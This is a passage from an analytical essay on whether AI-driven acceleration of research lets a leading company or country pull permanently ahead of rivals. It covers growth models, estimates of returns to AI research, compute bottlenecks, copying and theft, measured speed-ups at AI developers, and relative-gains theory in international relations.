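| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 1 point a year |
| 10 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 3.3 points |
| 15 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2 | 10 points |
| 19 | 20.00 | 3.33 | 6 | 83 points |

The follower is always exactly five years behind. It reaches 1 in year 5 and 2 in year 15, while the leader reached those levels in years 0 and 10. An observer who assumed that the initial growth gap would last would expect the ratio of leader to follower to be 1.5 in year 19, but it is 6.

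To hold the ratio at 1.25, the follower would have to shorten its time lag as fast as the leader's doubling time shrinks. The lag would have to fall to two and a half years by year 10, 15 months by year 15 and three months by year 19.

### Why the acceleration has to end

The formula makes the leader infinitely large in year 20, which cannot happen. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that such a model can still describe part of a real process well, as exponential growth describes the early spread of a population that later runs out of room. AI could run into limits on what a given kind of chip or algorithm can do, on training data, or on intelligence itself.

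A second limit is the time each round of improvement takes. In a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, which Ord describes, AI researchers double the speed of computers and then think twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and infinitely many fit into four years. But training a model or building a chip factory takes some minimum time. Ord proves that if a round can never be shorter than some fixed length, growth cannot become infinite in a finite time, no matter how large each improvement is.

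Whether growth approaches infinity matters less for the balance of power than it might seem, because a lead can widen greatly without it. In one of Ord's examples, growth is 10 percent in the first month, 20 percent in the second and 30 percent in the third, so the level after t months is close to e^(0.05t²) times the starting level. If a rival follows the same path three months behind, the leader is 1.6 times as far along when the rival starts and 23 times as far along nine months later.

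Ord thinks growth may go through several phases. The table adds a rival that always lags by six months. The doubling times are only illustrative.

| Phase | Leader's doubling time | Leader's size relative to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Humans do the research | 12 months | 1.4, constant |
| AI shortens each round | Falls from 12 months to 1 | Rises |
| AI does all the research at its minimum round length | 1 month | 64, constant |
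| Progress reaches a ceiling | No further growth | Falls back to 1 |

The follower can catch up completely if both sides have the same ceiling. If the leader in the earlier example stops at 20 in year 19, the ratio falls by 1 each year, from 6 that year to 1 in year 24. A lower ceiling also limits the lead. With a ceiling of 4, the ratio would never exceed 2.

The follower still has to survive until then. In year 19 the leader has 86 percent of their combined resources, enough under the static model's rules to eliminate the follower at once. The leader could also use its lead to raise its own ceiling. The Forethought essay suggests that a country far ahead might claim most of the energy and materials in the solar system, so that others could later match its technology but not its resources.

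These ratios all depend on the choice of scale. Ord notes that chess programs' ratings have risen roughly linearly while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially, though both measure the same progress. For the balance of power, the right scale measures whatever determines who wins a contest, and nobody knows how to convert a model's test scores to that scale.

### When does AI research speed itself up?

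The main reason to expect superexponential growth in AI is that AI models can do AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which AI models add to the research workforce, the larger workforce builds better models, and those models add to the workforce again. Better software can feed back into research almost immediately, whereas new chips take years to design and manufacture, so the loop could speed up even with a fixed amount of computing power.

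The opposing force is that new ideas get harder to find, because researchers make the easiest improvements first. The balance between the two forces depends on r, the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If AI does all the research, doubling efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. If r is above 1, the extra researchers more than make up for the greater difficulty of finding new ideas, and progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate, and if r is below 1, progress fades.

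If twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^((1 − r)/r) times as long as the one before. Under the same assumption, the last column shows how much the leader's efficiency must grow before a 1.25-fold lead becomes twofold, if both actors have fully automated their research and have equal computing power.

| r | Time for each doubling compared with the last | Leader's growth before its lead reaches 2 |
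|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | Never, because the lead shrinks |
| 1 | The same | Never, because the lead stays at 1.25 |
| 1.07 | 4% shorter | About 40 million-fold |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | About 1,100-fold |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter | 14-fold |
| No diminishing returns | 50% shorter | 4-fold |

The last row is the formula from the start of this section, which therefore describes an extreme case in which ideas never get harder to find. For the balance of power, how far r exceeds 1 matters at least as much as whether it does, which is the focus of much of the literature. When r is 1.07, progress accelerates but the lead hardly widens.

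Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else held research back, full automation would make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half. In the simple model behind the table, a 1.25-fold lead would grow to between 5-fold and 7-fold by the time progress was ten times as fast.

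The most recent estimate is lower. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates efficiency, which is how much research a unit of computing power can do on tasks that AI can already perform, from capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can perform. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, a fixed amount of computing power is spread over more and more tasks. A lasting acceleration requires returns above 1 on both.

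Tadepalli divides the annual growth of efficiency, 0.92 in logarithmic units, by that of research staff, 0.86, to get efficiency returns of 1.07. The returns on capability are higher, at 3.45. Both estimates are very uncertain, with a 95 percent range of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. Both returns exceed 1 in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, but Tadepalli cautions against reading this as the probability of an acceleration, because the data are noisy and come from past AI development. Better data on efficiency alone would remove almost half of the uncertainty about whether both returns exceed 1.

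Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express the condition as a product of three numbers: how much research improves algorithms, how much better algorithms improve AI models, and how much better models add to research. The product must exceed 1. Using an index of model ability built from many benchmarks, they estimate that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent to meet this condition. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9 percent since coding agents appeared, but they think this figure has been rising.

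Acceleration may also be limited to narrow abilities. AI may become extremely good at making algorithms more efficient, a task where a computer can check the result quickly, but improve more slowly at tasks whose success is harder to measure. A company could then pull far ahead in research capability while its lead in wealth or military strength grew slowly.

A lead can still matter if r is below 1. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Leading developers now employ thousands. The first developer to automate its research could therefore grow rapidly at first, even if its growth later slowed, and its lead would widen until its rivals automated theirs.

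### Is computing power the bottleneck?

The estimates of r mostly concern whether AI can supply enough thought. But researchers also have to test their ideas by training models, and those experiments need computing power that better software cannot create. Tadepalli's model includes the computing power that runs the AI researchers but not the computing power for their experiments.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that the answer depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, which measures how easily thought can replace experiments. If it is above 1, enough additional AI researchers can make up for a fixed supply of computing power, for example by designing experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, computing power limits research effort however many AI researchers there are, and acceleration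 would require ideas to become easier to find as knowledge accumulates. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because if ideas did become easier to find, a fixed number of human researchers would have been enough to cause an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing power from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used far more of it per researcher. Taken at face value, this gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means research labor can easily replace computing power. Whitfill and Wu then assumed instead that progress depends on how many experiments a company can run near the size of its largest model. Each such experiment became more expensive as models grew. Under this assumption, the elasticity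 fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers doesn't help unless the company also runs more experiments.

The same data thus support almost opposite conclusions. The second estimate also relies on the weak assumption that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development computing power for experiments in 2024 and 10 percent for final training runs. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their second result could be badly wrong if the ratio changed a lot over time.

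Chan and colleagues consider the question open. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, but researchers can already make some predictions from very small ones, and AI may learn to predict better.

A lead could still widen if computing power were scarce. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips, and this loop can compound too. But the leader's growth would then depend on how fast it could buy or build hardware, which is slower than improving software and easier for rivals to see.

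Limited computing power could also reduce the value of copying algorithms. An appendix by Cunningham and colleagues discusses evidence that many past improvements in algorithms worked best at large scale. In an extreme version of this, capability equals the smaller of algorithm quality and training computing power, multiplied by computing power. Suppose the leader has 100 units of each, and a follower with 50 units of computing power steals its algorithms. The leader's capability is 100 × 100, or 10,000, and the follower's is 50 × 50, or 2,500, which is a quarter of the leader's.

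Outside AI research, physical inputs matter even more. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) models research in general as a mix of thought and physical inputs such as laboratories, with a weight of 0.7 on thought. In that model, a hundredfold increase in thought alone raises research effort only about 25-fold, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. A leader in AI would therefore need laboratories, factories and robots to turn its research capability into a similar lead in everything else.

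### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

The Forethought essay considers whether a country could dominate the others by growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. Once AI and robots can do nearly all work, a country can use its output to make more workers, who produce more output. The essay predicts that this will make growth superexponential, though it notes that most economists do not expect advanced AI to accelerate growth much. If larger economies then grow faster, the largest would eventually produce more than 99 percent of world output. This would require output to double every couple of years or faster.

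Trade changes which economy counts as the largest. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, but if all other countries traded with each other, they would form an economy three times as large and outgrow it. A country or trading bloc therefore has to start with more than half of world output to grow faster than everyone else combined. The threshold for predominance is the same, but here a majority matters because of its effect on growth.

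According to the essay, a leader in AI could plausibly reach that threshold. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. A country with a quarter of world output cannot increase its share eightfold, but if the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's rose eightfold, from 1/3 to 8/3, its share would be about 73 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

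But a bare majority would be a weak advantage. Even in the essay's formula, which has no diminishing returns, a bloc with 51 percent would have to grow almost 25-fold before it was twice as large as the rest. Before then, small differences in policy or luck could easily put the rest ahead.

The leader would also have to limit its trade with the others, but no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for instance, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. In the essay's hypothetical, a sudden break in trade would cut every country's output to a third, so a leader with a majority of total output would keep that majority. The leader could accept a brief loss, separate gradually, or threaten a break to get terms that let it keep outgrowing the others.

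This depends on the damage being roughly equal. If a leader with 60 percent of world output lost two thirds of it and the others lost only half of theirs, each side would be left with 20 percent of the original total, and the leader would no longer have a majority. Countries that control essential supplies may therefore have more influence than their size suggests, at least until the leader learns to replace those supplies.

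The essay also considers whether a majority would be afraid to set a precedent. Suppose 100 people each control 1 percent of the economy, and 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresees this may refuse to join the first bloc. The same fear protects the three rulers with powers of 3, 4 and 5 in Acemoglu and colleagues' example.

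According to the essay, this protection could fail in four ways. Members might accept the risk, as coup plotters do. A shared ideology might convince them that the bloc will not split again. AI might let them make binding promises to each other, which fits Wagner's warning about agreements between attackers. Finally, the majority might be a single country whose government can prevent a split. This last case seems the most worrying, since a state or company that already obeys one authority does not need to solve the problem of a later split.

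According to the essay, it is unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that a single company could outgrow the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more than half of the world's physical capital, which is worth about $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion and had nine months before a rival caught up, its factories and robots would have to double every month. The essay estimates a doubling time of about a year for the period just after human-level AI, and at that rate the same growth would take more than eight years. A later note adds that the company might have better technology by the time its software stopped improving rapidly, which would make faster doubling more plausible.

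### Can copying keep up?

Forethought's essay treats diffusion as the most serious objection to its argument. Followers can copy technologies that the leader had to discover. This is partly why Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods of the twentieth century. Even OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1 helped others build similar models, because it showed that giving a model more computing power to think improved its answers. Followers can also train their models on a leader's outputs, hack into its computers, or buy its products and take them apart.

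The leading country's own companies would have strong reasons to spread the technology. AI could supply almost unlimited thought, but thought is most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are abroad. An American AI company might earn a great deal by showing German factories how to build better robots, but those robots would be in Germany. The essay concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop such sales. It argues that this effort would most likely come from a bloc of allies that extended existing export controls, or from a small group that had seized power.

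However, secrecy might become easier once AI does the research. Spies and careless employees cannot reveal what no human at the company knows, and it may be simpler to stop AI models from leaking secrets than to stop thousands of people. The leader's AI might also defend its computers better than a follower's AI could attack them. And if the follower relies on human engineers, they will study the leader's new products at human speed while the leader moves on.

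Whether the lead widens therefore depends a lot on how good the follower's own AI is. Suppose the leader's research runs at 100 times its normal speed, and human engineers would need two years to copy a new product. The leader would make 200 years' worth of ordinary progress in that time. If the follower's AI makes copying ten times as fast, the delay falls to about ten weeks, but the leader still makes 20 years' worth of progress. The follower would be no further behind than in normal times only if copying also became 100 times as fast. That speedup seems possible if the follower can buy access to nearly the best AI, but unlikely if it has to use models that are six months old.

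Theft can do more than ordinary copying, because a stolen model gives the follower the leader's progress without the work. In the example with the five-year lag, if the follower steals a one-year-old copy of everything the leader has in year 19, it rises from 3.3 to 10 and cuts the ratio from 6 to 2. A one-year-old copy stolen in year 10 would have left a ratio of 1.1. The faster the leader grows, the more recent the stolen material has to be to keep the ratio low, so a single theft is unlikely to be enough.

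Sabotage shortens the time lag only by as long as it delays the leader. If it delayed the leader by one year, the follower would be four years behind instead of five, and when the leader reached a size of 20, it would be 5 times as large as the follower instead of 6. Repeated sabotage could close the gap, but the leader could also sabotage the follower and lengthen the lag.

Writers disagree on whether these forces would be enough. Whitfill and Wu quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" if AI helps to build smarter AI. *Against racing to AGI* questions whether the first country to build human-level AI could dominate the others, and points out that if it cannot, they may catch up in time. Followers have the best chance of catching up through theft and copying if they start while the leader's doubling time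 is still long, because the same delay leaves them much further behind once that time has shortened.

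## Is AI already giving its leaders a faster growth rate?

By late 2026, there was good evidence that AI had sped up research in at least one leading AI company. There was much less evidence that any company was pulling away from its rivals, which would change the balance of power. If AI speeds up everyone's research equally, nobody's share changes. A growth gap appears only if a leader speeds up and the others do not, or do so later.

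Time lags are a confusing way to tell these cases apart. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives Anthropic's figures for an index that combines many test scores. Models from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had been gaining 15.5 points a year, but from the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 they gained 28.8 a year. Suppose a follower was 7.8 points behind, which is six months of progress at the old pace. The table shows its position a year after the leader speeds up, with the case of no change for comparison.

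| What happens | Difference in points | Time lag |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody speeds up | 7.8 | 6.0 months |
| Everyone speeds up at once | 7.8 | 3.2 months |
| The follower repeats the leader's path six months late | 14.4 | 6.0 months |
| Only the leader speeds up | 21.1 | 8.8 months |

If everyone speeds up, the follower seems to be catching up, although the difference in points is unchanged. If the lag stays at six months, the follower seems to be keeping up, but the difference in points has almost doubled. In that case, the leader grows faster for only six months, after which both improve at the faster pace. The gap in growth rates continues only in the last case.

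### A doubling at Anthropic

The most detailed measurement from inside a leading company is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

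METR found that Anthropic's index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It can say less about work whose success is harder to define.

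Reasonable alternatives in the analysis give speed-up estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. In Anthropic's spring data, moving the date of the change of pace from Opus 4.5 to the next model, Opus 4.6, also raises the estimate from 1.86 to 4.28. The higher figure is weak evidence of a new trend because it rests largely on one jump of about 8 points in the two months from Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview.

Unreleased models strengthen the case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that with public models alone, one could still argue that the pace changed only once, in a jump at Mythos. The recent internal models make that view hard to defend and raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The best models also already get nearly everything right on many of the tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving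 rapidly*, a METR study of public models, warn that abilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure.

METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably helped to start the acceleration in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

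The redactions put rivals in roughly the position Debs and Monteiro describe, where a buildup is hard to observe. The secrecy that stops rivals from copying a faster method also stops them from learning how much faster it is. They now know that a speed-up exists, but they have to rely largely on METR's assessment of its size.

In an earlier public disclosure, in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that a private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the difference between the versions need not have been concealment. But a rival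 government that read only the public version would have had a less accurate picture.

The factor of two matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed an early warning threshold, although METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from those models were low. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed.

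### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it has probably sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment.

Cotra treats a model's capability as training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so capability's growth rate is the sum of theirs. Researchers directly improve only the algorithms. If algorithms supplied half of the earlier growth, they have to improve three times as fast as before to double capability's growth rate. If they supplied two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's part in it.

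Better algorithms require both research labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra gives the two equal weight, so the pace of research is proportional to the square root of their product. Doubling the pace through labor alone then takes four times as much labor, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic's human workforce grows at about its old rate, so the contribution from AI has to keep rising to hold progress at the new pace. Cotra therefore suggests that the speed-up of labor may now be about tenfold, and Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

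The agreement between those two numbers means less than it seems to, because the result depends heavily on the weights. If labor had a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5, a pace two to three times as fast would require only 2.7 to 4.8 times as much labor. With a weight of 0.3, it would require 10 to 39 times as much. People are also bad at estimating how much time a tool saves them.

Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, starts instead from the fact that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If the code is as good and as concise as before, Kwa's models all imply that coding agents have at least doubled researchers' effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the assumption about quality and concision is a large one, since AI models can easily write more code than a task needs.

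METR's finding bears on whether computing power is a bottleneck. On Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic estimate, extra research labor achieves almost nothing without more experiments. If AI labor caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, that estimate is probably too pessimistic for present conditions. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

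### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has published more about what its AI agents do than about how fast its models improve. *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company's account of its own research, reported that its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, they had worked less than the humans did. People still did nearly all of the high-level planning, and in the preceding six months they had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

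A November follow-up by OpenAI, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, estimates how often agents finish a task without any help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

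If agents instantly did 46 percent of all research work and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be 1.85 times as fast as without agents, compared with 1.3 times at the March figure. The real effect is probably smaller, because people have to choose and check the tasks, and the figures cover only work that researchers decided to hand over. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than its measures of activity, since the tasks hardest to automate become the bottleneck.

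The inputs are growing fast. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson) values researchers' use of agents at the prices outside customers pay. If use doubles every month while the success rate takes seven months to double, much of the additional use must be going into harder tasks, more attempts or less valuable work.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, in an interview that The News International reported. He may have been describing newer work. But both statements could also be true of the same period, because if ideas are getting harder to find,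 a company may need a lot of help from AI just to keep its old pace.

### Is any company pulling away?

Anthropic's doubling and DeepMind's steady pace would be a large growth gap, but each company measures itself on its own index. METR also ran its analysis with models from all developers and got a speed-up of 1.4 instead of 1.9. METR suggests that its method may have understated Anthropic's earlier scores, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, so the difference may not mean that the leader is speeding up more than the field.

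In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist responds to METR's report by tracing each company's best scores on the public version of the index. The best score in the field began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models such as o1. Nearly all of that acceleration came from OpenAI, which overtook its rivals. Anthropic's scores kept rising at their earlier rate in 2024, then began to rise about twice as fast in late 2025, and Anthropic caught up. Because Anthropic was catching up, its acceleration did not double the pace of the whole field a second time.

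On this view, Anthropic may have adopted late what had already worked for OpenAI. METR would then have measured a method spreading from one leader to the other, not the start of a feedback loop. The timing fits METR's suspicion that AI was not the only cause of the acceleration in late 2025, but the argument conflicts with METR's guess that AI now accounts for most of it. If Anthropic's pace rose again with no new method to explain it, that would favor METR's interpretation. Even on nostalgebraist's account, Anthropic is now improving somewhat faster than OpenAI, because it was also somewhat faster before.

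The difference in growth is clearer in revenue. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) finds that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If OpenAI's growth is taken as 3.5-fold, the gap between the two companies' continuous growth rates is about 105 percentage points a year, larger than any gap in the earlier table of times to a majority. Anthropic started out smaller, so much of its faster growth was catching up, and a company's revenue rarely grows tenfold a year for long.

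Todd's figures also show how a faster company can make the whole field appear to accelerate. Combined revenue at the companies he tracks grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. If one company starts with 90 percent of revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with 10 percent and grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second, 6.6-fold in the third and 8.2-fold in the fourth. The combined rate rises because the faster company's share of revenue grows, reaching 88 percent by the end, even though neither company accelerates.

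The usual measure of the gap between American and Chinese developers is how many months a Chinese model takes to match the best American one. The research group Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that this lag had averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. A few months earlier, it had estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. The two figures are hard to reconcile because the strongest Chinese models are mostly open-weight, so the estimates evidently depend a good deal on the method of comparison.

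Both estimates also predate most of the acceleration that METR measured. If Chinese developers are still seven months behind a leader that has doubled its pace, the difference in capability is about twice what it was. They would have to cut the lag to three and a half months to keep the difference at its earlier size.

Distillation, or training a model on a rival's outputs, makes followers look closer to the leader in research capability than they are. A distilled model may match the leader's on familiar tests even if its developer could not have made the same progress alone. Distillation does still spread capability, and it can keep the lag short for as long as it continues. But it depends on access to the leader's outputs, so a leader that kept its best models to itself could lengthen the lag without improving any faster.

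Unreleased models distort the measured lag because researchers usually count from one public release to another. If the leader holds each model back for three months and the follower releases immediately, a public lag of six months is really nine. If both hold models back equally long, the errors cancel. A change in the delay is most misleading. If a leader starts waiting four months instead of one, perhaps for extra safety tests, it will appear to lose three months of its lead even though its actual position hasn't changed.

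A leader's internal models matter more for its growth rate than for comparisons of products, because the leader uses them in its research. A public coding agent speeds up every company that buys it, including the seller's competitors. A leader can speed up its research relative to theirs only with what it keeps for itself, such as a better internal model or far more computing power to run it. If a leader waited longer to release its models, some of the speedup that the whole field now shares could go to the leader alone.

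### National economies

In January 2026, the White House's Council of Economic Advisers published *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, named after the period when industrializing countries began to grow much faster than the rest of the world. The council asks whether AI could cause a second divergence. It treats AI's future effect on growth as uncertain and concentrates on what it can already measure: investment in AI, the performance of AI models and how widely people use them. It finds clear leaders on these measures, many of which double every few months.

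These are mostly signs that a divergence could come, since a country can invest heavily in AI long before the investment raises its growth rate. Growth statistics do not yet show a divergence. In 2025 the American economy grew by a little over 2 percent and the Chinese economy, by official figures, by about 5 percent, so the country with the best AI models was growing more slowly than its main rival. A change would also be slow to appear in the statistics. Building data centers counts as output immediately, whether or not the AI inside them makes anyone more productive, and an extra percentage point of growth is hard to distinguish from an ordinary good year.

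A gap of that size would not threaten the balance of power soon. A country with a quarter of world output would need about 110 years to reach half if it grew 1 percentage point faster than everyone else. The council also describes American policy as seeking dominance partly through technology exports. Exports bring in revenue and may make other countries dependent on American suppliers, but they also raise the buyers' growth. Forethought's essay suggests that a country trying to outgrow the world would have to restrict such exports.

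## Do rivals refuse good deals because gains compound?

If a country exports AI technology to a rival that gains more from the trade, the exporter becomes richer but its share of all resources falls. Political scientists argued for much of the 1980s and 1990s about whether states refuse such deals. They mostly compared the gains from a deal at one moment, but the answer can change if the deal also raises growth rates.

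### The dispute over relative gains

Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that an insecure state has to ask who will gain more from a deal, because the other side may use a larger gain to do it harm later. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, turned this argument against theorists who expected international institutions to help states cooperate. In his view, a state will refuse or leave an arrangement that benefits its partners more, even if its own gains are large. He suggested that a state judges a deal by

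utility = own gain − k × (partner's gain − own gain)

where k measures how much the state minds the gap. Grieco thought k was above zero even between allies.

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, points out that under the formula, a state should accept some deals that Grieco's claim implies it will refuse. If a state gains 25 and its partner gains 60, the claim implies that the state will refuse. But if k is 0.7, its utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, so it should accept. Lieshout also objects that Grieco ignores what happens without a deal. A state that an enemy would otherwise destroy should join an alliance even if its ally gains far more.

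In 1991 Duncan Snidal argued that relative gains matter less when there are more states. The reason is that a state's share of all resources rises whenever its part of the joint gain is larger than its present share. Suppose two states have 100 units each, and a deal gives one of them 10 and the other 20. If they are the only states, the share of the state that gains 10 falls from 50 percent to 48. If three more states have 100 units each and take no part in the deal, its share rises from 20 percent to 21, because it moves ahead of those three even though it falls behind its partner.

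In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco replied that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and Snidal offered a further proof that his result did not depend on them. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, still finds two inaccurate assumptions behind the result, one of which concerns the use of absolute amounts to compare gains. If countries with 200 and 100 units both grow by 10 percent, the smaller one falls another 10 units behind, which Grieco's formula counts against it, even though their shares do not change.

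*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) models states that want only absolute gains. They worry about relative gains when the losses from fighting would be low enough for a state to use force, because a partner could then turn its larger gain into an attack. If the losses would be too high, the gap does no harm and the states can cooperate. Grieco called the model constructive but thought it left out other reasons for states to worry about relative gains. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's essay, supports Powell's view and treats a state's concern for relative gains as something to explain, for example by whether attack is easier than defence.

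### What compounding does to a deal

Suppose two actors, A and B, have equal resources that grow at a continuous rate of 3 percent a year. They can make a deal that raises A's growth rate to 5 percent and B's to 6 percent.

| Years after the deal | A's resources compared with no deal | A's share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% higher | 47.5% |
| 30 | 82% higher | 42.6% |
| 50 | 172% higher | 37.8% |
| 100 | 639% higher | 26.9% |

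Whether A should accept the deal depends on what B can do with its majority. If the larger side always wins, as in Niou and Ordeshook's model, B can take everything soon after the deal begins, including A's extra wealth.

Suppose that B attacks in year 30, the war destroys a fifth of all resources, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of resources. A still ends up with an average of 3.6 times its starting resources, compared with 2.5 times if it had refused the deal and lived in peace. In this example, the deal leaves A worse off only if B's 57 percent of the resources gives it more than about a 71 percent chance of winning. This supports Powell's view that the gap matters only if the side ahead can use it.

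A can also spend some of its gain on defence. Morrow (1997) argues in *When Do “Relative Gains” Impede Trade?* that trade leaves a state better off unless it has to spend its entire gain on the military, which would happen only if the benefits were divided very unequally. He concludes that concern about relative gains should not block trade even between rivals. In the example, if B spends 3 percent of its income on its military, A can match that spending in year 30 with 4 percent of its own income.

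Morrow's argument is convincing for ordinary trade but weaker for a technology that opens a large growth gap. If B keeps spending 3 percent of its income, A would need its whole income to match that spending after about 350 years with a growth gap of 1 percentage point, but after less than 12 years with a gap of 30 points.

A could also protect itself by cancelling the deal later. If A did this in year 30 and both actors returned to 3 percent growth, A's share would stay at 43 percent. Cancelling would not restore the share A had already lost, so A needs to review the deal often enough to act in time. If reviews are five years apart, a 1-point gap in growth rates makes B 5 percent larger relative to A between reviews, while a 30-point gap makes it 4.5 times as large.

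A may also have less influence at each review. In Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1997), territorial deals can change the sides' bargaining power. A deal that raises growth can do the same, even if neither side gives up anything at the start.

Third parties help A for a while. Suppose three other actors start at the same size as A and B, stay out of the deal and keep growing at 3 percent. A's share rises from 20 percent to 25 percent by year 30, which is consistent with Snidal's argument. But as the outsiders' share shrinks, they protect A less. A's share peaks at about 27 percent after 60 years, and B passes half of all resources about two years later. If every growth rate were ten times as high, B would pass half after about six years.

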